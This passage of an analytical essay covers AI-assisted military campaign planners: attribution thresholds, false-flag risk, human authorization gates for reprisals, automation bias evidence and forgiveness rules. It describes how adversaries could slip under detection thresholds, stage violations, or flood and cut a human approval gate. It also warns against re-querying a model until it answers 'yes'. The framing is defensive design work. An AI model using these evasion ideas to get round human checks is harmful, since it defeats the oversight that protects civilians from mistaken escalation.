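In the model, one attacker's behavior also affects the others. If one country begins to attack more often, the defender becomes more suspicious of that country after any given attack and less suspicious of everyone else. The others then run less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. As Wolitzky put it in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, reflexively retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". Similarly, if an enemy is already bombing substations, a campaign planner is less likely to suspect any third party that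 hits one.

Better sensors can weaken deterrence. In an example from the paper, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, one kind of signal points to Saudi Arabia with certainty, and another implies a 76% probability that Israel is guilty, so both countries face retaliation and hold back some of the time. Then Iran improves its sensors and detects Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look like Saudi ones. The signal that pointed to Saudi Arabia is now ambiguous, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia is no longer deterred and attacks at every opportunity. This makes the other signal less reliable, and the probability that it implies Israeli guilt drops below 75%. Iran then retaliates against neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

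Detection and identification are best improved together. A sensor network that registers every explosion near a power station but cannot tell who caused it could leave the planner's side worse protected than a smaller network that also tracks where missiles come from. Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in the model.

### When more certainty weakens deterrence

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, every attacker strikes more often when a higher threshold makes the defender less willing to retaliate. Less obviously, extra evidence can have the same effect, even when it is perfectly reliable and the threshold doesn't change.

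In their example, North Korea is the only attacker and the threshold for retaliating is 50%. The United States, the defender, sees a suspicious signal after three quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the suspicious signals. Then American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which they can find after a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. When a suspicious signal comes without the snippet, the United States retaliates only a third of the time, because a real attack might well have revealed the snippet. North Korea now attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

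The example is less discouraging for a campaign planner than it seems, because the same numbers imply that mistaken retaliation falls from 12.5% of all cases to 5.6%. The defender would still have been better off without the snippet if being attacked is the greater harm. But if mistaken retaliation can set off a cascade, reducing it may justify accepting more attacks. The model cannot be used to decide this because it does not include cascades. Its attackers never respond to a retaliatory strike, so it understates *F* and makes aggressive responses look better than they would be between two armed states.

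A related result is more directly useful. Baliga and colleagues also examined a defender who can commit to a policy in advance, as a written rule in a planner would do. Such a defender deters more attacks, but not by retaliating more across the board. In one of their examples, the committed defender responds to the strongest signal three quarters of the time instead of half, and to a middling signal never, instead of half the time. Once strong evidence reliably brings a response, attacks become rarer, so a larger share of the middling signals are false alarms. This supports a high threshold, provided that the response really does follow when the evidence passes it. (The model also finds that giving the defender a weaker option for retaliation can undermine deterrence, which matters for limited releases.)

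The model treats attackers and defenders as separate groups. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues consider what would happen if every country could be both. If A wrongly blames C for an attack by B and strikes C, then C may strike back and the violence spreads. But if C cannot tell who hit it, it may not respond at all, and the confusion would keep the violence from spreading. Such confusion might exist between hackers, but it is hard to imagine after an air raid on a power station.

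### Staying below the threshold

An enemy that knows roughly how much evidence the detector needs can plan its strikes to leave less than that. It might attack during a storm that has already brought down power lines, or use a weapon that several armies own. If it can keep the detector's confidence in each violation at 85%, a threshold of 90% will never release the limit, even though on average 85% of such strikes are deliberate violations. Simple rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have the same weakness. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, lost in an early tournament to a program that could defect on every other move.

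Bayes' rule provides part of the remedy. If an enemy arranges many unexplained fires, the share of fires that are deliberate rises, so a detector that updates its prior will need less evidence to classify the next one as deliberate. A detector that kept its prior at 2% throughout the war would miss this change. But updating the prior takes time and requires some incidents to be solved, and other suspects or bad luck can also produce a run of fires.

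Deniable proxies make a different part of the finding uncertain. If a militia fires the rockets, the detector may show conclusively that the strike was deliberate but provide little evidence of whether the enemy ordered it. The soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied any involvement. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that originates on their territory. A planner's rule could similarly hold the enemy responsible for every group it arms. The enemy could then no longer avoid responsibility by attacking through those groups, but a militia could release the limit against its patron's wishes, as could anyone able to imitate the militia. A narrower rule might cover only groups that the enemy directs, or that use weapons it alone can supply. The designer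 has to choose in advance how much control amounts to responsibility, because sensor data cannot settle that question.

### Staged violations

A third party can also stage a violation and plant evidence against the enemy. These false-flag operations are common in cyberspace. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker who wants to avoid blame will prefer to imitate an aggressive country whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against such a country.

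In wartime the declared enemy fits this description better than anyone else, so if a conditional constraint names one enemy, third parties know whom to imitate. Their motive may also be worse than that of the model's impostor, who wants to escape retaliation. A third party hoping for a wider war wants the retaliation to happen and to hit the wrong country, and it will put more effort into faking evidence as the detector's threshold rises.

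Staging, like other common causes of error, can fool every sensor at once. If a staged strike produces the same reports as a real one, no number of those reports can distinguish the two, and the probability that the enemy was responsible depends only on how common each kind is. For that probability to reach 90%, real violations by the enemy must be more than nine times as frequent as convincing fakes. If there is one convincing fake for every two real violations, the probability cannot exceed 67%.

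A detector can exceed that ceiling only with evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce. Debris with the enemy's markings is easy to plant, but a radar track that follows a missile from a launcher deep in enemy territory is much harder to fake, especially if a neutral country's radar also recorded it. The threshold should therefore require at least one source of this kind, however strong the other reports are in total. Motive deserves some weight. A strike that gains the enemy nothing and comes just as a third party is losing its influence should lower *p*, though a clever enemy could time a real strike to fit that pattern.

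This requirement disadvantages honest victims of real attacks. Some real violations will leave only evidence that could have been faked, and with *F* at nine times *M*, the formula keeps the limit in place in those cases.

### Adding up small incidents

If an enemy keeps each incident below the threshold, the detector could assess the incidents together. Suppose each of ten small strikes has a 60% chance of being a deliberate enemy act, independently of the others. The probability that at least four of them were deliberate enemy acts is 94.5%, so the detector could apply a 90% threshold and make that finding about the group, even though no single strike meets the threshold.

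The calculation depends heavily on the doubts about each strike being unrelated. If the same militia carried out all ten strikes and the only question is whether the enemy controls it, then the enemy is responsible for all of them or none. The probability for the group stays at 60%, even after a hundred strikes. Pooling therefore works well against an enemy that hides individual strikes among accidents, but poorly against one that works through a proxy.

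Pooling incidents can also turn weak evidence into a false finding. If ten incidents have one positive report each, and each has a 28% chance of being a real strike, then treating them as independent gives a 96% chance that at least one was real. But each 28% figure is based on the same 2% prior. If the enemy is observing the limit, the true prior is zero, and all ten reports are false alarms of the kind that any large set of incidents produces. A designer should set the number of violations required for a pooled finding well above one, fix the period and the types of incident beforehand, and also count the incidents that proved innocent.

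Pooling incidents helps third parties cause a release, since ten small fires are easier to stage than one convincing missile strike. It also removes an allowance that may help keep the peace, because commanders on both sides sometimes lose control of a unit and need a few incidents to go unanswered. Baliga and colleagues leave open whether a defender should reserve retaliation for the largest attacks and tolerate constant low-level intrusions. A cautious designer could let a pooled finding trigger an investigation or a warning to the enemy, but lift the limit only if at least one incident also passes the threshold on evidence that would be hard to fake.

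## Human authorization of reprisals

Even when a violation finding passes the evidence threshold, the government may decide that responding would do more harm than good. The law of war already restricts who can make that decision for belligerent reprisals.

### Who may order a reprisal

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, counts 174 parties. For most of them, no official of any rank could lawfully order a reprisal against a protected power station. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Britain joined but reserved the right to take such reprisals after serious and deliberate attacks of the same kind.

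Where reprisals are still lawful, the main legal sources agree that local commanders may not order them, but differ on how high the decision has to go. In the Kupreškić judgment of 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a decision "at the highest political or military level". The text of the judgment in the ICRC's *Charges* shows that the judges said this in passing, since they had already concluded that reprisals against civilians were unlawful and were listing the conditions that would apply "even when considered lawful". The tribunal repeated the requirement in 2007 in the case of Milan Martić, who had ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb and called them retaliation. The conditions mattered to the defence in that case, and the judges described them as well established in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, according to The Practical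 Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Reprisals*.

Under Rule 145 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, reprisals that other law does not prohibit "are subject to stringent conditions". The rule's text does not specify who decides on them. Moir cites Rule 145, the UK manual and several scholars for a list of conditions that includes authorisation at government level.

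The UK military manual has the strictest wording. As quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), it bars even commanders-in-chief from taking reprisals on their own initiative and requires Cabinet-level clearance for every request. The US manual is looser, with authority "generally held at the national level". A chief of the defence staff acting alone could therefore meet the tribunal's requirement but not the British one. Britain also rejects the tribunal's view that customary law bans all reprisals against civilians, so its stricter authorization rule does not depend on accepting the tribunal's other views.

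If a power station is a lawful military target, striking it is not a reprisal, and the law leaves the decision to the ordinary chain of command. A designer still has good reason to send every release to the national level, because the enemy may respond without considering whether the strike was legally a reprisal. A local commander also sees only one sector, may have just lost soldiers there, and cannot negotiate with the enemy's government.

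### A gate for releases

A gate is a point in the planning process that a release cannot pass without approval. The gate below follows the legal conditions, and its time limits are examples.

A human must approve any step that loosens the limit on striking power stations, whether that is lifting the limit, adding targets or extending a release that is about to end. Steps that tighten the limit need no approval, so any commander in the chain can suspend a release immediately.

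The defence minister, or a deputy named in advance, can release the limit only after the detector records a violation finding, and may refuse to release it even then. The commander who would carry out the strikes can give an opinion but has no vote.

The minister decides on the basis of a file, which should contain:

- the evidence for the violation, with the original sources, the age of each one and any step that an AI system performed
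- the evidence against it, including innocent explanations and other suspects
- the alternatives, such as a protest, a warning or an attack on military targets that the constraint never protected
- the enemy's predicted reply, what the planner's side would do next, and how the exchange could end
- the exact release requested, with a list of targets and an end date.

Staff outside the planning cell should write the file, because the planner gains from a release. The section on alternatives also has a legal purpose, since a reprisal is lawful only as a last resort. The prediction of the adversary's reply will be the weakest part of the file. If staff use a language model to help write it, they should run the model many times and report the full range of answers.

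If nobody answers within 24 hours, the request lapses and the limit stays. Under the opposite default, a request would take effect unless somebody objected, so the limit could be released just because reviewers were busy or a cable was cut. Keeping the limit when nobody answers means that some real violations will go unanswered, but this is preferable whenever a false release would do much more harm than a missed violation.

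An approval should be a signed message that names the targets and an end time, for instance 72 hours later. The separate program that holds the limit accepts no other form of approval, and it restores the limit when the time runs out. If new evidence clears the enemy before then, the detector can suspend the release. The program also logs who opened the file, how long they spent on each part, what they decided and why.

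The log must include refusals, and staff should not be able to resubmit a refused request without new evidence. Otherwise they could keep asking until somebody approved it, just as a planner could keep querying a model until it returned a "yes".

### How well people check a machine's advice

The gate is useful only if officials read the file critically. People sometimes rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) or reject it when it is good (algorithm aversion).

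*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The paper compared them with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

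On the easier tasks, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%). The higher figures are more relevant to a gate because its purpose is to stop unfounded requests.

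Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These rates probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy tasks with AI advice that the design would produce, about 524 (236 cadets × 5 tasks × 4/9). The 516 trials therefore seem to include cases in which the AI confirmed an answer that was already right. A cadet who kept that answer would count as rejecting the advice.

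The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. A label such as "validated" on a violation finding could therefore sway a minister, so it should appear only if the test conditions resembled those of the war.

The experiment only loosely resembles a decision about reprisals. Cadets aged about 22 looked at pictures of aircraft, and no superior was pressing them for an answer. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI systems likewise reveal little about how people use them under stress and within a hierarchy. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a minister who opens a request for release knows immediately what the staff want. A gate could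 copy the experiment by having the minister read the evidence and write down a probability before the recommendation appears. That should help, although Kahn and colleagues didn't test showing the advice first.

Reviewers may make more mistakes when a detector is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a detector has been right 50 times in a row, officials may barely check its next finding. Designers could add test files with known flaws, much as airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray queues, and have the program ignore any approval of a test file, though each test would take up some of the officials' time.

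People can also override a machine's correct output. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The gate guards against this kind of error because officials who distrust a finding of "no violation" still cannot release the limit. If they distrust a correct finding of a violation, the limit stays in place.

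Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from Lavender, a targeting system, as if they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, more careful final reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the standard they were applying was itself too loose or too strict.

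### Nine minutes for each request

Suppose three officials staff the authorization gate and receive 20 requests an hour. Together they have 180 minutes, or nine minutes per request if only one official reviews each. Requiring all three to read every request leaves each official three minutes per request.

Three readers are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If each had an independent 8.3% chance of accepting an unfounded request, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases. But they read the same file, so if it omits a crucial fact, they will probably all make the same mistake. With three minutes each, they are also less likely to notice the omission.

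Suppose 20 requests arrive each hour and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Three officials working separately can review 12 an hour, so the queue grows by eight an hour. After six hours, 48 requests are waiting and a new one will wait four hours, so the officials will be tempted to skim. If 5% of requests are unfounded, that is 24 of the 480 that arrive each day. Five officials could review every request properly, and if they stop 90% of the unfounded ones, 2.4 a day get through. If three officials skim and stop only 70%, 7.2 get through. These rates are invented, but even one false approval a day would be enough to start a chain of reprisals.

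Reducing the number of requests would help more than hiring more officials. Staff should send one request for each violation finding, not one for each planned strike. With two findings a week, a minister can spend hours on each. If requests arrive at 20 an hour, either somebody is using the authorization gate to approve individual targets or an adversary is flooding it.

### Review under load in the Iran war

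The US war with Iran gives some idea of how human review works at high volume, although approving targets in an ordinary campaign is a different task from approving a reprisal. According to The Decoder, the Maven system, working with Anthropic's Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, February 28, 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds over 24 hours. This is a count of suggestions, though some accounts treat it as the number of targets struck, and it doesn't show how many people checked them or for how long. Maven also proposed how to strike, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

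On the same day, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and a UN mission later counted 157. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) concludes that at least one American missile hit the school. More than 120 days after the strike, the US government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings.

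The evidence that the intelligence was out of date is strong. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. An analyst's note about the school never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three anonymous sources said the targeting platform displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

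AI's role in the Minab school strike is still unclear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the fault lay with the people who compile target lists over many years. By September, Bloomberg was citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who named overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. This summary of Bloomberg's reporting comes from Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and its headline overstates the findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted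 Minab Strike* (2026) adds Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the compound on a list years ago, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and an officer could have approved it without checking. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the web. That holds only if someone asks the system to make those checks, and Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested such a comparison.

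The warnings matter more to the design of a gate than who or what chose the target. Albergotti describes a normal procedure in which people review each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis. Reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to suspect a school. Human approval could not correct a record that omitted the most important fact, and a warning did not help when officers could dismiss it. A release gate should block any request that relies on old evidence until somebody has rechecked that evidence. The false report about a Chinese ship also got further than it should have because nobody had rechecked the sources in time.

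Reviewers were also scarce. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported that US Central Command, which runs the war, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. If the workload stayed the same, each case would get a tenth of the time. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder mentions the idea of an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have found the school, because it would not depend on the military's own database, but a person would still have to read whatever it flagged.

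### Current policy on human control

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate, and it contains no rule on reprisals. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, but not before each use. The directive does not cover decision-support systems such as campaign planners.

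In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is one sentence long, has no means of verification, and doesn't apply to conventional strikes on power stations. Even in a nuclear crisis, a government could comply with the statement while a false finding of a violation determined which options its leader saw, because a human would still make the final choice.

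Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a broader political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The cadets' results suggest that training may help, though Kahn and colleagues could not show that it caused the difference.

In the United States, the January 2026 strategy memo has since put speed ahead of caution, while Central Command's new procedures add checks. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. All of these policies concern the use of weapons or the quality of advice. None specifies who may lift a conditional constraint, so a military that wants to require human authorization for that step will have to write the rule itself.

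### Attacks on the gate

An adversary can flood the gate by causing dozens of suspicious incidents at once. The limit stays in place unless officials approve a release, so flooding does not directly cause one, but it can hide a real violation. If officials can review only 12 of 20 requests in an hour and take them in random order, they have a 60% chance of reaching the real one. The detector should therefore apply its evidence threshold before anything reaches the gate, and officials should review the most destructive incidents first. A third party that wants a wider war would instead flood the gate in the hope that a tired official approves a staged violation. Requests should lapse when the queue grows too long, so that officials do not have to approve anything faster than they can read it.

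A more serious threat is that an enemy cuts the link between the capital and the military headquarters. It can then bomb power stations for as long as the link is down, knowing that nobody can approve a reprisal. A government could respond by giving the headquarters authority to order reprisals whenever it loses contact, but that would encourage a third party to cut the link and stage a strike on the same night, when the headquarters would have the least information. It is safer to name several deputies in different places and maintain more than one way to reach them. Most of the deterrent also survives a delay if the enemy expects a reprisal once the link is restored, unless the enemy could win the war during the blackout.

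An enemy that knows approval takes 24 hours can also use that time to attack ten power stations instead of one. A designer can reduce this risk by delegating authority for defence but not for reprisal. Local commanders may then shoot down incoming missiles, attack the aircraft and launchers carrying out the raid, and move their own forces without waiting for approval. Directive 3000.09 makes a comparable distinction by not requiring senior review for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack.

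This distinction also answers the main military objection to a gate, which is that it slows the response. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) acknowledges a serious case for autonomy, because a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy gains an advantage. That advantage matters greatly when intercepting a missile that will land in four minutes, but much less for a reprisal, which is meant to change what the enemy does over the following days or weeks.

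A planner or an officer may present a reprisal as defence. For example, an enemy power station might supply the radar that guides enemy bombers, so bombing it would arguably protect the planner's own cities. If the rule allows strikes on those grounds, most of the enemy's grid could qualify as a defensive target. A simple answer is to state in advance that a strike on a power station never counts as defence, however useful it would be. This will sometimes forbid a strike that would have stopped an attack. A government that cannot accept this should name the few exceptions before the war.

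### When leaders want to escalate

Requiring political leaders to authorize reprisals assumes that they will be more careful than their commanders. Leaders see more of the war and have to answer for its consequences, but they also face voters and rivals, and may have wanted the escalation from the start. In the late summer of 1940, political leaders made the decisions to bomb Berlin and London.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid are a recent example. President Putin defended them by saying, "Yes, we are doing this. But who started it?" According to the Lieber Institute's article, the attacks were unlawful, and they would have needed approval at the highest level to qualify as reprisals. They probably had that approval, since Putin defended them in public. But they failed other conditions, because revenge cannot justify a reprisal and the scale of the attacks was out of proportion to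 anything Ukraine had done. In the 1980s, Iran and Iraq also bombed each other's cities while claiming a right of reprisal.

Leaders can weaken an authorization gate before any crisis begins. For *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) spoke to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. They said the Trump administration had lowered the authorization level for lethal force, broadened the categories of targets, inflated threat assessments and fired inspectors general. Leaders may also assign blame prematurely. According to Erfan, Trump publicly blamed Iran for the Minab strike long before the US investigation was finished. A planner that treated his statement as evidence could have recorded an American strike as an Iranian one.

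These cases suggest that seniority alone is a weak safeguard, which is why a reprisal should require a violation finding as well as the minister's approval. Local commanders should also be able to add an objection to the file, because they may know that the shell that hit the transformer came from their own side. The cases don't show that leaders escalate more often than commanders do, because a minister's quiet refusal is harder to find in the record than an approval that starts a famous chain of bombings.

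A determined leader can still get around these safeguards by replacing the detector's staff or cancelling the constraint. A gate cannot prevent this if the leader controls it, but it can force the leader to act under their own name and record a change of policy, instead of presenting the decision as an automatic response to an enemy violation. A record that only the leader's appointees can read would provide little accountability, so a copy of the log should go to a body the leader cannot dismiss, such as a court or a legislative committee.

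## Forgiveness and cooldown rules

A minister who approves a release decides to answer one violation, but that decision does not determine how the exchange will end. The violation may still have been an accident, because evidence thresholds and human reviewers miss some errors. Forgiveness rules leave some violations unanswered, or return a side to restraint after it has responded. Cooldown rules impose a fixed wait before a response or between responses. Both can cut an escalation cascade short, but they also reduce the penalty the enemy faces for some violations.

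### Four ways to end an echo

The power-station rule, read literally, is what game theorists call permanent retaliation. If 1% of moves go wrong, two sides that both use it keep the peace for about 50 rounds on average and then strike each other for the rest of the war. Permanent retaliation did badly even without such errors in two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, described in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000). It came 7th of 14 entries in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it finished last among the 39 programs that never struck first.

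Four other rules respond to violations and can still bring peace back after an error.

Generous tit-for-tat works like tit-for-tat, except that a side leaves each of the other side's strikes unanswered with probability *g*.

Tit-for-two-tats, as described earlier, answers only two strikes in a row, so one stray missile draws no answer.

In *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers describes three states in contrite tit-for-tat: content, provoked and contrite. A content side spares the other side. If the other side strikes it without cause, it becomes provoked and strikes until the other side spares it. If it strikes by accident, it becomes contrite, spares the other side and accepts retaliation without striking back. After A's stray missile, B strikes once, A does not retaliate, and both sides spare each other from the third round on.

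A side using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After A's stray missile, A earns 5 points and strikes again, while B earns 0 and switches to striking. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch back to sparing.

The table covers the case where both sides use the same rule and only one error occurs. Its last column instead gives the highest average score per round that an enemy could earn against each rule in a long war without errors. Keeping the peace earns 3 points a round.

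| Rule | Strikes after one stray missile, counting it | Strikes after one false report | Most an enemy can average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no end | no end | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2 on average | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | no end | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Tit-for-two-tats recovers from errors fastest, but an enemy can exploit it by striking every other round. The enemy then alternates between scores of 5 and 3, while the restrained side alternates between 0 and 3.

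Contrition works only if the side that made the error knows about it. When B acts on a false report, A has nothing to be contrite about, so it retaliates and the echo begins. A contrite campaign planner also needs a detector that records its own side's errors. If its own side fired a stray missile, the enemy's next strike of similar size would then count as retaliation and not release the limit.

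Win-stay, lose-shift handles both kinds of error, but it would be a strange policy. A side that hit a power station by accident would have to hit another on purpose, because the rule repeats any move that scored well. Against an enemy that strikes in every round, a side following the rule alternates between striking and holding back. It averages half a point per round, while the enemy averages 3, as much as in peacetime.

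### How much generosity is safe

Game theorists label the four payoffs in the power-station game with letters: *T* (temptation) is the 5 points for striking while the other side spares, *R* (reward) is the 3 for mutual restraint, *P* (punishment) is the 1 for mutual strikes, and *S* (sucker's payoff) is the 0 for sparing while the other side strikes.

Suppose an enemy strikes once against generous tit-for-tat and then returns to restraint, in a war with no end in sight. It gains *T* − *R* at once. In the next round it suffers an answer with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it *R* − *S*. The strike pays only if

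*T* − *R* > (1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*), or *g* > 1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*).

An enemy that strikes in every round gets *T* whenever the other side forgives its last strike and *P* whenever it does not, an average of *gT* + (1 − *g*)*P*. That is better than peace only if

*g* > (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*).

Generosity is safe up to the smaller of these two limits. With the payoffs above, the first is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. At *g* = 1/3, a single strike gains the enemy 2 points and then loses it 3 × 2/3 = 2, so it has no net gain. Striking in every round brings the enemy 2.33 points per round, and would leave it better off only if *g* were above 1/2.

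The next table shows what a designer gains in return. The chain lengths come from the earlier formula, with *q* = 1 − *g*. For *g* = 1/3, the chain length is 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3 acts.

| *g* | Average acts after one error | Each side's points a round, with 1% errors | Enemy's gain from one strike | Enemy's gain per round from constant strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end | 2.25 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.91 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
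| 0.2 | 5 | 2.95 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.97 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.98 | +0.5 | 0 |

Forgiving one strike in ten recovers most of what is lost to noise. In the first three columns, both sides are generous. If only the planner's side is generous and the enemy answers every strike, then at *g* = 1/3 the chain averages six acts when the planner's side made the error and five when the enemy did.

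The figure of one third also appears in simulated evolution. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeated a 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which error-prone strategies spread when they scored well. Strategies close to tit-for-tat drove out the aggressive ones within 250 generations. Versions that forgave 10%, then 20%, then 30% of defections replaced them in turn, and the process stopped at 30%. When Grim placed the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful, the best forgiveness rate rose to two thirds. Two states at war are not a population of neighbours who copy success. Against a single enemy, a forgiveness rate of two thirds would make constant striking worth 3.67 points a round to that enemy.

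There are good reasons to stay well below one third. Nobody can measure *T* for a real enemy, and the limit falls quickly as *T* rises, from 2/3 when *T* is 4 to 1/6 when *T* is 5.5. The limit also falls when the war may end soon, to 0.26 if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another and to 0.17 if that chance is 80%. At exactly one third, the enemy breaks even on a strike while the other side loses 1.67 points over the two rounds, so an enemy that values the damage for its own sake would strike.

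Missed violations and responses refused at the authorization gate count against the same allowance as forgiven violations, because the enemy doesn't care why its strike went unanswered. Under the earlier rule that requires three positive reports out of three, the detector finds 86% of real strikes. To leave no more than a third of all strikes unanswered, the planner's side could forgive at most 22% of the strikes it detects. If the detector missed a third of real strikes, the planner's side could forgive none.

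### Forgiveness in noisy tournaments

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three of the four rules by running them with noise against the programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and by using an evolutionary simulation and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against programs that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against programs that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. According to Gevers, generous tit-for-tat usually forgives 10% of defections in this literature, so its success does not depend on forgiving at a rate near the limit.

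In a noisy tournament published in 1991, the effective programs were generous, cooperating more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that forgiveness also supports stable cooperation when players take turns, even when there are both errors and exploiters.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code of all 63 programs and ran them again. With 1% noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped well down the ranking. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. One program that overtook tit-for-tat, by Otto Borufsen, is a useful model for a planner. It normally plays much like tit-for-tat but has special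 moves for escaping alternating defections and mutual defection. Every 25 turns it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it stops cooperating if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile.

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, by Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, examines 195 strategies in tournaments that include 1,150 with noise of up to 10%. The paper recommends generosity in noisy settings, but some of its data suggest the opposite, since strategies that more often cooperated immediately after a defection tended to finish lower, with or without noise. Much of this is probably because the randomly selected fields contained many strategies that exploit forgiveness. A planner needs information about whether its one main enemy exploits forgiveness, which a ranking averaged over 195 strategies cannot provide.

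### What people do when errors are possible

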